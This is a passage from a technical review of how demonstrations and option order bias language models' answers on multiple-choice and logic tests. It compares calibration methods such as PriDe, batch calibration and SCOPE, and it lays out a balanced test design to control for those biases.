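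In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) average each answer's log-probability over a separate calibration set in which each answer is correct equally often, then subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on the rest of the test. The calibration set needs known answers, but 100 questions were usually enough.

A cheaper precaution is to remove only part of the lean. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, divide each probability by the batch average raised to the power α:

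corrected p(y) ∝ p(y) / average(y)^α, with α = 0.75

Setting α = 1 removes the whole lean and α = 0 removes none. In the example above, the answers to the harder questions would still be wrong with α = 0.75, since 0.40 / 0.55^0.75 = 0.63 and 0.20 / 0.15^0.75 = 0.83. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correction lowers accuracy when one answer is extremely common. They used it in prompts without demonstrations and also averaged over rotated option lists. On two sorting tasks with 20 options, it raised mean accuracy over eleven models from 73.7% to 75.2% on one and from 66.8% to 67.5% on the other.

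Zhou and colleagues also tried varying the strength of the correction, using labelled questions to choose it. This raised the small PaLM 2's average from 74.3% to 75.3%. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, and accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points on each of the three rounds of ANLI.

### Demonstrations that change with each question

Some testers choose different demonstrations for each question, such as the solved problems most similar to it. The answer pattern then changes from one prompt to the next, so a single correction cannot fit every prompt. Calculating a separate correction for each question would solve this, but it requires three extra runs per question, one for each content-free input.

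Surprise Calibration, from Tan and colleagues, uses information that the model produces while it reads the prompt. At every "Answer:" in the demonstrations, the model assigns probabilities to the possible answers before it reaches the correct one. An answer to which it gave a low probability counts as surprising, and Tan and colleagues found that more surprising answers generally shifted the model's later predictions further towards that answer. For each demonstration, the method records one number per possible answer:

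```
s(correct answer)    = − log p(correct answer)
s(any other answer)  =   log p(that answer)
```

For instance, if the model gives A 80% and B 20%, and the correct answer is B, the numbers are 1.61 for B and −0.22 for A. A small recurrent network, which processes items in order, reads the numbers for all the demonstrations and produces an adjustment a(y) for each answer:

log corrected p(y) = log p(y | question) + a(y)

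The network learns the adjustments from questions with known answers. Because it processes the demonstrations in order, it can learn a recency bias or the opposite tendency, which Tan and colleagues observed in these models.

They tested two Qwen2.5 models with three demonstrations per question, selected for the words they shared with it. The averages cover eight classification tasks.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-3B, RTE | Qwen2.5-7B, RTE |
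|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| Contextual, for each question | 72.8% | 78.2% | 72.9% | 79.1% |
| Batch, one for the whole task | 76.5% | 78.8% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Linear probe (uses known answers) | 76.8% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| Surprise | 78.7% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |

Surprise Calibration did best on average, but some of its advantage over batch calibration comes from training on known answers. It beat the linear probe, an earlier method that also trains on them, by 1.9 and 1.3 points. On RTE with the larger model, all three of the better methods scored the same.

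The size of the surprise may also matter less than the method's name suggests. When Tan and colleagues kept only the sign of each number, accuracy on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI fell by less than a point, and on MNLI it rose by 0.7. The signs record only which answers the demonstrations had and in what order. A network given only the answer pattern can therefore learn most of a useful correction, at least on these tasks.

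The method is of limited use on logic tests because it needs known answers. The network has to learn how each model responds to answer patterns, and a tester with enough spare questions to train it could use them to measure the bias directly.

### Multiple-choice questions and newer models

The results so far come mainly from tasks whose answers are meaningful words. Bhatt and Ivanova compared contextual calibration, batch calibration and their own method on several formats, including lettered options, with two demonstrations per prompt. bAbI has simple yes/no questions about short texts, and some of the questions need a step of deduction (Nathan is a pianist and pianists like oranges, so does Nathan like oranges?). In SNLI, the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B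 and its instruction-tuned version.

| Test | Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes/no) | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI (yes/no) | Instruct | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| SNLI (three answers) | Base | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| SNLI (three answers) | Instruct | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| MMLU, science subjects (A to D) | Base | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
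| MMLU, science subjects (A to D) | Instruct | 56.5% | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences (A to D) | Base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU, social sciences (A to D) | Instruct | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

On MMLU, contextual calibration seriously harmed the base model. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as half the total difference between the model's share of each answer and an even split, so a model that answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% has a bias of 0.15. On the social sciences, the correction raised the base model's bias from only 0.04 to 0.39, which is as uneven as giving one letter about 64% of the time.

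The demonstrations may explain this. Their answers were C and B, and when "N/A" replaces the question, the model has little besides those letters to base its answer on. If it relies on them much more heavily than it would with a real question, dividing by p_cf overcorrects in favour of A and D. Bhatt and Ivanova don't report the letters involved, so this is only a possible explanation, but it would fit the results on NonsenseQA, where models often followed the demonstration letters when the questions had no content.

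Batch calibration hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, but it may still have changed how often the model chose each letter. When a test's correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, favoring one letter doesn't affect the expected accuracy of pure guesses. For a lettered test, the placement range would be a better measure of whether a correction worked, provided the tester estimates the bias from questions with a balanced key.

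In some recent tests, neither correction solved the problem. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, which half of them did. In 11 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model gave the same answer more than 85% of the time. Contextual calibration reduced the number to 10, and batch calibration raised it to 12. Of the eight combinations whose prompts had two fixed demonstrations, six were this one-sided before correction, five after contextual calibration and six after batch calibration.

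Batch calibration can leave predictions this uneven because it balances the average log-odds, not the number of answers on each side. Suppose the log-odds in favour of a fault are 0.5 for nine extracts and −3.5 for the tenth. The average is 0.1, and after subtracting it the model still predicts a fault in nine of the ten. Patel and colleagues did not examine whether this explains their results.

By contrast, giving the models three labelled extracts similar to the one being tested left no one-sided combinations, even without calibration. Patel and colleagues conclude that a fixed correction for each label can't replace information about the particular case.

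Corrections also rarely carry over to other prompts. Bhatt and Ivanova applied the averages from one setting to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the gains in both accuracy and balance. Only 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% between models or prompt formats met this standard. A tester who changes the demonstrations or their order will therefore probably need to estimate the correction again.

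Answer length can matter too. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that domain-context and batch calibration generally beat contextual calibration on Llama-3.1-8B, but all three struggled when some labels were several tokens long. Option letters avoid this problem because each is a single token, but it would return if the model had to repeat the full text of an option.

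### Access to probabilities, and answers after a chain of thought

All these methods need the probability of every possible answer, which providers of closed models often don't supply. Even with an open model, the tester has to read the probabilities at the point where the model would give its answer. Zhang and colleagues check this by adding up the probabilities of all the option letters, and in most of their tests the sum was close to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.000, because the model's chat format puts another marker before the answer. The letters could still be ranked by probability at that point, and the resulting answers looked plausible, so the tester could not have detected the mistake from the answers alone.

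A long chain of thought creates a more basic difficulty. The probability of a letter then depends on the reasoning r that the model happens to write:

P(letter | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(letter | question, r)

The correction can act directly on the last factor, but the demonstrations may have influenced the reasoning. Once a model has written an argument for A, it might give A a probability of 99.7% and each other letter 0.1%. Dividing by the p_cf from the first example gives 2.49 for A and 0.005 for the others, so the answer is still A whether or not the argument was biased. There is also no obvious content-free version of the prompt. A model that reasons about "N/A" will probably write that the question is missing, which is little evidence of how it would treat a real question.

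*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that calibration methods need a fixed list of possible answers. A lettered test has such a list for the final choice, but not for the reasoning that leads to it. Correcting a single step can fail even in short outputs. Guo and Yuan built the correction into their diffusion models' step-by-step generation. It lowered one model's share of "positive" answers from 89% to 51%, but had no effect on some other pairs of labels and sometimes overcorrected.

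A tester could instead sample many complete answers to each question and treat the share of each letter as its probability. Bhatt and Ivanova mention sampling as a less precise option for closed models. With 20 samples, the estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of about 11 points, which is large compared with many of these biases. Sampling also leaves nothing to correct if biased demonstrations lead the model to the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, because every other letter then has a share of zero, which stays zero whatever the divisor.

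## Measuring and correcting a model's own preference for letters

A model may favour certain letters before it sees any demonstrations, so testers need to measure those preferences first to isolate the effect of the demonstrations. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured them in 20 models, mostly early open ones such as Llama, on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the science test ARC. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter and no demonstrations, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5 leaned towards C (32.3%). Llama-30B scored 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

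They summarise such differences as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters that hold the correct answer, called the accuracy spread here. Five demonstrations lowered the average spread on MMLU from 12.4 to 9.4 points, but the spread rose in three of the 20 models on MMLU and in nine on CommonsenseQA. Demonstrations could also change which letter a model preferred: Llama-30B avoided C without demonstrations and favoured it with five. Measuring only the five-shot prompts would make the preference for C look like the model's own.

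### Letter or place?

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked a small version of Llama 2 whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. It might have preferred positive answers, the last option or the letter B. When they swapped the words, the model leaned towards "(B) Negative", so it did not simply prefer positive answers. When they printed the B option above the A option, the model still leaned towards B, so it did not simply prefer the last option either. When they used the labels P and N instead, it classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones correctly.

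Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea to longer lists. They shuffled the letters but left the options where they were, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, so any difference between letters has to come from the model's preference for the letters themselves. The spread in GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. They conclude that letters are the main cause of the spread and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

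Removing the letters also changed the form of the answer, so that step alone doesn't show which change mattered. Results were also less consistent across the open models. Without letters, the spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama-30B and rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B, perhaps because Llama-2-13B's letter prior and position bias had partly cancelled each other.

Zheng and colleagues advise against removing letters because it usually lowers accuracy, but this advice applies less well to few-shot tests. Without demonstrations, removing letters lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. With five demonstrations, it raised average accuracy by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points, possibly because the examples showed the models how to answer in the unfamiliar format.

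Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, found that an option's position affected models' answers more than its letter did. Reversing the letters without moving the options changed 24% of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU, while reversing the options with their letters attached changed 31%. Across three commercial models and six tests, moving the options changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons.

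The two results may differ because Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while the accuracy spread grows only when the changes favour particular letters. A model can change many answers without favouring any letter overall.

### PriDe: a letter prior from a few questions

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, estimates how strongly a model favours each letter by moving the options of a few questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, a fixed preference for the letter and the model's belief in the text beside it:

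```
P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(text at letter i)
```

The tester asks each of these questions once per rotation, moving the options one place each time, so that every text appears once at every letter. Averaging the log-probabilities over the n rotations gives

```
(1/n) Σ log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + constant
```

The constant is the same for every letter, because each letter has been paired once with every text. The differences between the averages therefore come only from the prior, and no correct answers are needed to calculate it. PriDe averages the priors from about 5% of the questions and uses the result on the others:

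```
corrected P(text at letter i) ∝ P(letter i) / prior(i)
```

An invented question with two options, X and Y, shows the calculation:

```
                        X at A, Y at B      Y at A, X at B
P(A), P(B)              60%, 40%            86%, 14%
odds of A against B     1.5                 6
prior odds of A         √(1.5 × 6) = 3      3
corrected odds of A     0.5                 2
```

The uncorrected model answers A in both orders. After the correction, it prefers Y by two to one in both. The prior includes both position bias and the preference for the letter itself, because A is always first in an ordinary list, but the correction works without separating them.

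For CommonsenseQA, the table compares PriDe with averaging each answer text's probability over all five rotations. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the 20 models.

| Correction | Spread, no demonstrations | Accuracy change | Spread, five demonstrations | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | – | 11.6 | – |
| PriDe, 5% of questions | 6.3 | +1.7 | 6.0 | +1.1 |
| All rotations | 2.0 | +7.9 | 2.1 | +5.5 |

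PriDe removes about half of the spread. It improves accuracy only slightly, because many of the answers it changes were already right or remain wrong. In one run on MMLU, it changed 11.8% of Llama-30B's answers. Of those, 31% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. The model had usually given its original answer with low confidence, and the new answer was typically one of its two most probable options.

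The same calculation can isolate the effect of the demonstrations. A tester estimates the prior on the same questions with and without demonstrations, then divides each letter's prior with them by its prior without them. Suppose the prior for A to D is 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% without demonstrations, and 45%, 20%, 20% and 15% with them. The ratios are 1.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, so the demonstrations have roughly doubled the weight of A relative to each of the other letters.

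Such an estimate applies best to similar prompts. Zheng and colleagues could reuse a prior from one subject on another, but this worked slightly less well with five demonstrations, as one would expect if each subject's examples add their own bias. The bias can also change with the number of options. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked models to pick their own answer from a list. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two options but strongly favoured the later ones with three or five. In the models they examined most closely, longer answers strengthened any existing bias.

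### When a model hesitates between two options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, suggest that reordering the options changes a model's answer mainly when the model is uncertain between its top choices. One of their five tests was the three-option logical deduction task from BIG-Bench. For each question, they looked for the orders that helped and hurt the model most.

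| Model | Demonstrations | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 96.3% | 89.0% | 99.3% |
| InstructGPT | 0 | 64.0% | 24.6% | 98.7% |
| InstructGPT | 5 | 64.7% | 17.3% | 96.0% |

Demonstrations barely narrowed the range in GPT-4 and widened it in InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. These ranges are much wider than a placement range would be, because the order can differ from question to question. A model can also produce a wide range without preferring any letter. If it made a new random guess for each of the six possible orders, it would get 0.1% of questions right in every order and 91% right in at least one.

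Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested for uncertainty between options by having the models rank them. InstructGPT ranked the correct option first or second on 93% of the logical deduction questions, yet deleting the option it ranked last raised its accuracy only from 64.0% to 66.2%. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing wrongly between its top two options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also prompted the models with the question of whether more than one option was highly probable, and the output was yes in over 94% of the cases where reordering changed the answer. This evidence is weaker because they give no figure for the questions where reordering made no difference.

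Ok and colleagues' results for open models, mentioned in the first section, support the idea. They compared pairs of questions, one whose answer changed between orders and one whose answer did not. In a typical combination of model and test, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two leading options in 85% of pairs. A small gap also predicted changes among questions that the model got wrong in every order, where the figure was 76%.

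Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that position tends to matter most when the two leading options are first and last in the list, and least when they are next to each other, but the evidence is uneven. On CommonsenseQA, placing the two options side by side left only 23% of GPT-4's range, while the first-and-last arrangement alone reproduced 63% of it. On chemistry questions the two figures were nearly equal. On logical deduction, the side-by-side test was bound to support the finding, because fixing the positions of two of the three options leaves nothing to reorder.

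A majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction from 64.0% to 72.0% and GPT-4's from 92.3% to 94.3%. Asking for an explanation before the answer helped GPT-4 more (97.4%) but lowered InstructGPT's accuracy to 57.1%.

### How often answers change, and where they go

A model can choose letters unevenly because it changes many answers or because it changes only a few, all to the same letter. Ok and colleagues show how to tell these two cases apart when the tester asks every question with its K options in all K rotations.

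If the model chooses the same text in every rotation, its K answers fall once on each letter, so that question adds nothing to the unevenness. Only the questions with changing answers can. Let F be the flip rate, and let g be the share of the answers to those questions that goes to each letter. Then

```
share(letter)        = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(letter)
share(letter) − 1/K  = F × (g(letter) − 1/K)
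SD(share)            = F × SD(g)
```

The last line follows because multiplying every deviation by F multiplies the standard deviation by F. SD(g) is the skew, which measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters. Both F and SD(g) can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

The first row below shows the tie-breaking model from the first section, which guesses on 40% of the questions and keeps the same letter for each guess when the options move. Among its answers that change, A's share is 45 points above an even 25%, and each other letter's share is 15 points below. The standard deviation is √((0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) / 4) = 0.26, and multiplying by 0.4, the share of questions it guesses on, gives 0.104.

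| Flip rate | Changing answers at A, B, C, D | Skew | All answers at A, B, C, D | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.260 | 43%, 19%, 19%, 19% | 0.104 |
| 24% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.433 | 43%, 19%, 19%, 19% | 0.104 |

The second model changes its answer on far fewer questions but always chooses A on them. A tester who only counts letters can't tell the two models apart. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama on LogiQA and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Their letter choices were almost equally uneven, but one model had a high flip rate and a mild skew, while the other had a low flip rate and a strong skew.

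Over 446 combinations of model and test, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose answer to a question changes must be wrong in at least one order. A model that is right 98% of the time on four-option questions can therefore have a flip rate of at most 4 × 2% = 8%. But among four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect, the correlation was still −0.88. The skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33). It followed the letter prior instead, and the answers that changed mostly went to the letters that PriDe's estimate favoured.

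Position bias can also be hard to detect when a model's accuracy is very high or low. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, in which the bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

The flip rate needs another control in models that don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations and repeated one of the rotations.

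| Model | Flip rate, four rotations | Changed between two orders | Changed when repeated in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often after a reordering than after a repetition, and even then much of its 34% flip rate is ordinary variation. There is no clear sign that order affects the other two models.

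### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method from Wei and colleagues that asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse. The method multiplies the two probabilities the model gave each option and picks the option with the highest product. The table covers tests with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are typical proportional changes, and the rest are in percentage points.

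| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Placement range | Accuracy | Questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly lowers the skew. With it, about as many questions started to flip between rotations as stopped. Dividing out the letter prior would have made the answers agree in all rotations if every question had had exactly the same prior. To check that the estimated prior was responsible for the lower skew, Ok and colleagues divided by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters, and the skew rose. Batch calibration had much the same effects as PriDe.

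Combining an option order with its reverse mainly lowers the flip rate, which matters when comparing models. Without correction, rotating the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs. PriDe left that figure unchanged, and the reversal method lowered it to 10.6%.

Reversing the order of the options removes some letter preferences completely, some in part and some not at all. In a four-option list, it swaps A with D and B with C. If a model favours A, the first option benefits in the original order and the last option benefits in the reversed one, so the product still favours the two outer options. An equal preference for A and B disappears because each option benefits once, while an equal preference for A and D remains in full. If a run of demonstrations with the answer A adds a constant preference for A, reversal would turn it into a weaker preference for both ends of the list.

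The fall in the flip rate also overstates the improvement. Of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal method, 39% settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across the orders. In 38% of these cases, the model had not been right in any rotation, so the method replaced several wrong answers with a single wrong one. A lower flip rate is evidence of more correct answers only if accuracy also rises.

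### The check with five demonstrations

Most of these results come from prompts without demonstrations. Ok and colleagues repeated the analysis with five demonstrations on nine of the twelve tests, including LogiQA, and got similar results. Differences in skew accounted for 34% of the variation in unevenness between models and tests, compared with 35% without demonstrations. (The calculation uses logarithms, which turn the product of flip rate and skew into a sum.) The correlation between skew and accuracy was −0.37 with demonstrations, compared with −0.33 without them.

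This shows that the method works on few-shot prompts, but not how much the demonstrations contribute to the skew. Ok and colleagues used the same demonstrations for every model and order, and they don't report how much the flip rate or skew changed when they added the demonstrations. Any preference caused by the demonstrations' letters would be part of the measured skew, since those letters stayed fixed while the test options rotated. As in Malik's LSAT trials, only changing the demonstrations' letters would show whether they are the cause.

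### Placing answers where the model seldom looks

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, change the test itself and leave the model's answers uncorrected. They first ask the model thousands of times to choose between meaningless options, and record how often it picks each place in the list. The correct answer to each real question then goes to place i with a probability that is higher the less the model likes that place:

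```
q(i) = (1 / p(i)) / Σ (1 / p(j))
```

where p(i) is the share of meaningless choices that went to place i. They also replace the letters with dashes. The aim is to stop a model from scoring well because the correct answers happen to be in its favourite places.

Their proof shows that a model which only follows its place preference is right with probability n / Σ (1 / p(j)), where n is the number of options. This equals chance, 1/n, if the model has no preference, and is lower otherwise. As the first section showed, an even answer key already limits such a model to 1/n on average.

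The table again applies both placements to the tie-breaking model, but now 70% of the model's guesses go to the first position instead of the letter A.

| Placement | Correct answers in first place | In each other place | Accuracy on guesses | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| SCOPE | 4.5% | 31.8% | 12.7% | 65.1% |

A model that knows just as much but guesses evenly would score 70% with either placement. SCOPE therefore replaces a possible bonus with a penalty of almost five points, without reducing the preference. It also gives each model a different, uneven answer key, which makes the models' scores harder to compare.

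In a preliminary experiment, Jeong and colleagues moved MMLU's correct answers to positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, and its score fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. The new answer key penalized the model for its letter preference. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that answer position had inflated the original score, but MMLU's correct answers were already spread fairly evenly over the letters, so there was little inflation to remove.

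The main results don't show that SCOPE removes the preference either. Jeong and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in the same order and counted how often the model gave the same answer. This measures random variation, not sensitivity to order. On 500 CommonsenseQA questions, SCOPE raised the number that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly all five times from 337 to 398. The number it answered correctly at least three times barely changed, from 419 to 417, and the number of consistently wrong answers rose from 34 to 59.

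SCOPE also moves the wrong option most similar to the correct one further from it. This made Claude 3 Haiku choose that option less often, though its accuracy stayed about the same. On a logic question, the most similar wrong option is often the hardest for a model to reject. Moving it to the far end of the list creates the arrangement in which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that position tends to affect answers most.

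### What the methods cost

The table compares the number of model runs for LogiQA's 651 test questions, each with four options.

| Method | Runs per question | Extra runs for 651 questions |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 1.15 | about 100 |
| Order and reverse | 2 | 651 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | about 2.15 | about 750 |
| All four rotations | 4 | 1,953 |
| Majority vote over ten random orders | 10 | 5,859 |
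| SCOPE | 1, plus the meaningless prompts | thousands of short prompts, once per model |

PriDe needs by far the fewest extra runs, but it doesn't change the flip rate. Reversal needs more than six times as many extra runs and makes individual answers more stable. On a test of this size, SCOPE may need more runs than all four rotations, although its measuring prompts are much shorter and a tester can reuse the result on other tests.

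These figures apply only if the tester can read the probabilities of the letters. GPT-3.5 did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt when they applied PriDe to it. A majority vote needs only the final answers, so it can be used with closed models and after a chain of thought.

Training can remove the extra computation at test time. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains a model on several orders of the same question and rewards it for choosing consistently. That may be useful to a developer, but a tester measuring an existing model can't replace it with a retrained one.

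Checking whether a correction worked takes more runs than applying it, because measuring the flip rate and skew requires every rotation. Even the full set of rotations misses some changes in answers. When Ok and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% over the four rotations. The rankings of the combinations of model and test were almost the same either way, so four runs per question are usually enough to compare models but not to find every answer that depends on the order of the options.

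## Designing a logic test that controls for demonstration answers

To measure how the demonstrations' answer letters affect a model, a tester must change the letters and nothing else. In a multiple-choice test, that means moving only the correct options. The design below uses four demonstrations and four options per question. It needs only the final answers, so it works with closed models and when a model writes a chain of thought before answering.

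### Moving only the correct option

The tester picks four solved questions from outside the test and keeps them in the same order. To change a demonstration's answer, the tester swaps the correct option with the one at the new letter. This is the first demonstration from the sample prompt, with worked reasoning added, before and after a move from B to D:

```
A. Nadia is a clerk in the office.
B. Nadia is not a clerk in the office.  B. Only clerks cycle to work.
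C. Nadia drives to work.                C. Nadia drives to work.
D. Only clerks cycle to work.           D. Nadia is not a clerk in the office.
Every clerk cycles and Nadia does       Every clerk cycles and Nadia does
not, so she is not a clerk. A, C        not, so she is not a clerk. A, B
and D do not follow.                    and C do not follow.
Answer: B                               Answer: D
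```

The letters in the reasoning have to change too, or the demonstration will contradict itself. Even correct relabelling changes which letter the model reads last before the answer (D on the left, C on the right). Describing the options in words and giving a letter only in the final line is safer. Options such as "none of the above" or "both A and C" can become wrong when the options are reordered, so the tester should leave out questions that contain them.

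If the tester reads the probabilities of the option letters, the spacing before each letter matters. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, therefore puts a space before every option letter, so that the "A" in the list is the same token as the "A" after "Answer:".

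### Four balanced sequences

With only two possible answers, a tester can try every pattern. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) covered all 16 patterns of four demonstrations in this way. Four letters allow 256 patterns, but four well-chosen ones are enough to balance the most important features:

```
Sequence 1:   A  B  D  C
Sequence 2:   B  C  A  D
Sequence 3:   C  D  B  A
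Sequence 4:   D  A  C  B
```

Every sequence contains each letter once, so no letter has a majority. Across the four sequences, each letter appears once in every position, including the last. Each letter also directly follows every other letter once, and no sequence runs through the alphabet in a way that a model might continue.

The tester combines each sequence with four rotations of the test options, so the correct test answer also appears once at every letter. That makes 16 prompts per question, or 8,000 model calls for 500 questions.

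To measure recency bias, the tester counts how often the model's answer matches the letter in each slot. A model that ignores the sequence gives the same answer to a question under all four sequences, and that letter appears in each slot once. Its answers therefore match each slot 25% of the time, whatever letters it prefers. Match rates of 23%, 24%, 24% and 29% across the four slots, in order, would indicate a preference for the letter in the last slot.

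However, the last slot always contains the same text, so the model might favour that slot's answer letter because the text resembles the test questions. Reversing the order of the texts for half of the questions separates the effect of the text from the effect of its position. The tester also needs to repeat the whole experiment with at least one other set of demonstrations, since accuracy depends on which examples are selected. Li and colleagues collected 50,000 answers per model and task to compare the effects of example selection and ordering.

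LSAT questions have five options, and no set of five sequences has all these properties. A set of ten can, but combining it with five rotations takes 50 prompts per question. Dropping the rule about which letter follows which reduces this to 25, because five sequences are then enough.

Balancing the answer letters across demonstrations provides a neutral reference, but not necessarily the highest score. On a set of Amazon reviews, *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports 87.8% accuracy with four positive demonstrations and 83.3% with two positive and two negative ones. A tester who searches for the best-scoring demonstrations may therefore choose an unbalanced set.

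### A cheaper version

A tester can instead give each question only one of the 16 combinations, assigned at random so that each combination gets about 31 questions. This takes 500 calls. The tester can still estimate average accuracy and the slot shares, but the placement range will be rough. Each letter has about 125 questions, so at 70% accuracy the difference between two letters has a standard error of 5.8 points.

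Because the model answers each question only once in this version, the tester can't measure the flip rate or identify the questions that the model answers correctly under every arrangement. The tester needs those questions to detect overriding.

An intermediate version uses four prompts per question. It pairs each sequence with a different rotation and changes the pairing from one question to the next. The 2,000 calls show whether an answer changes, but not whether the change came from the demonstrations or from the test options.

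For comparing models by their average scores with a fixed number of model calls, the best method may be to draw a new combination of question and demonstrations for each call. HELM, a broad suite of tests described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), instead runs three sets of demonstrations on every question. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that drawing new combinations gave more reliable results than running all three sets on fewer questions. This advantage depends on having enough questions, however. HELM's version of the LSAT logic games has only 230 test questions, so a tester who wants more precision there soon has to reuse them.

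### Diagnostic conditions

The balanced runs are the reference for four other conditions:

| Condition | Demonstration answers | Correct test answer | Prompts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | none | at each letter | 4 |
| Balanced | the four sequences | at each letter | 16 |
| Matched | all at one letter | at the same letter | 4 |
| Mismatched | all at one letter | at each other letter | 12 |
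| Meaningless questions | the four sequences, and all at one letter | none | 8 |

With 500 real questions and 100 meaningless ones, the full set takes 18,800 calls.

Comparing the runs with balanced answer letters to the runs without demonstrations shows what effect demonstrations have when their letters are even. They may show the model the answer format, or make it stick to an unsuitable method, as Malik suspected with GPT-4. The runs without demonstrations also show which letters the model tends to choose when it has no examples.

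Matched runs show how much a model gains when the pattern points to the correct answer. The tester should compare matched runs whose correct answer is at A only with balanced runs whose correct answer is also at A, so that a preference for A affects both equally. A gain in matched runs alone is not evidence that the pattern overrides the model's reasoning.

The 4 matched and 12 mismatched prompts together pair every demonstration letter with every test letter, and their average is a better check for overriding. In the invented model from the first section, tie-breaking leaves this average at 70%, the same as with balanced demonstrations, while overriding lowers it to 61%. The demonstration texts are identical in both conditions, so the letters must have caused any reliable drop.

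The more direct check requires questions the model knows, and the tester can use those the model answered correctly under all 16 balanced prompts. Lucky guesses almost never pass this screen. But a question the model gets right 95% of the time has a 44% chance of passing, and the model will still get it wrong in about one of every 20 new attempts. The tester should therefore run one of the balanced prompts again for each of these questions and compare the mismatched answers with this fresh run.

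Meaningless questions, like those in NonsenseQA, are useful mainly for ruling out an effect of the answer pattern. If the pattern doesn't affect a model's answers even to these questions, there is little reason to expect it to affect answers to real ones.

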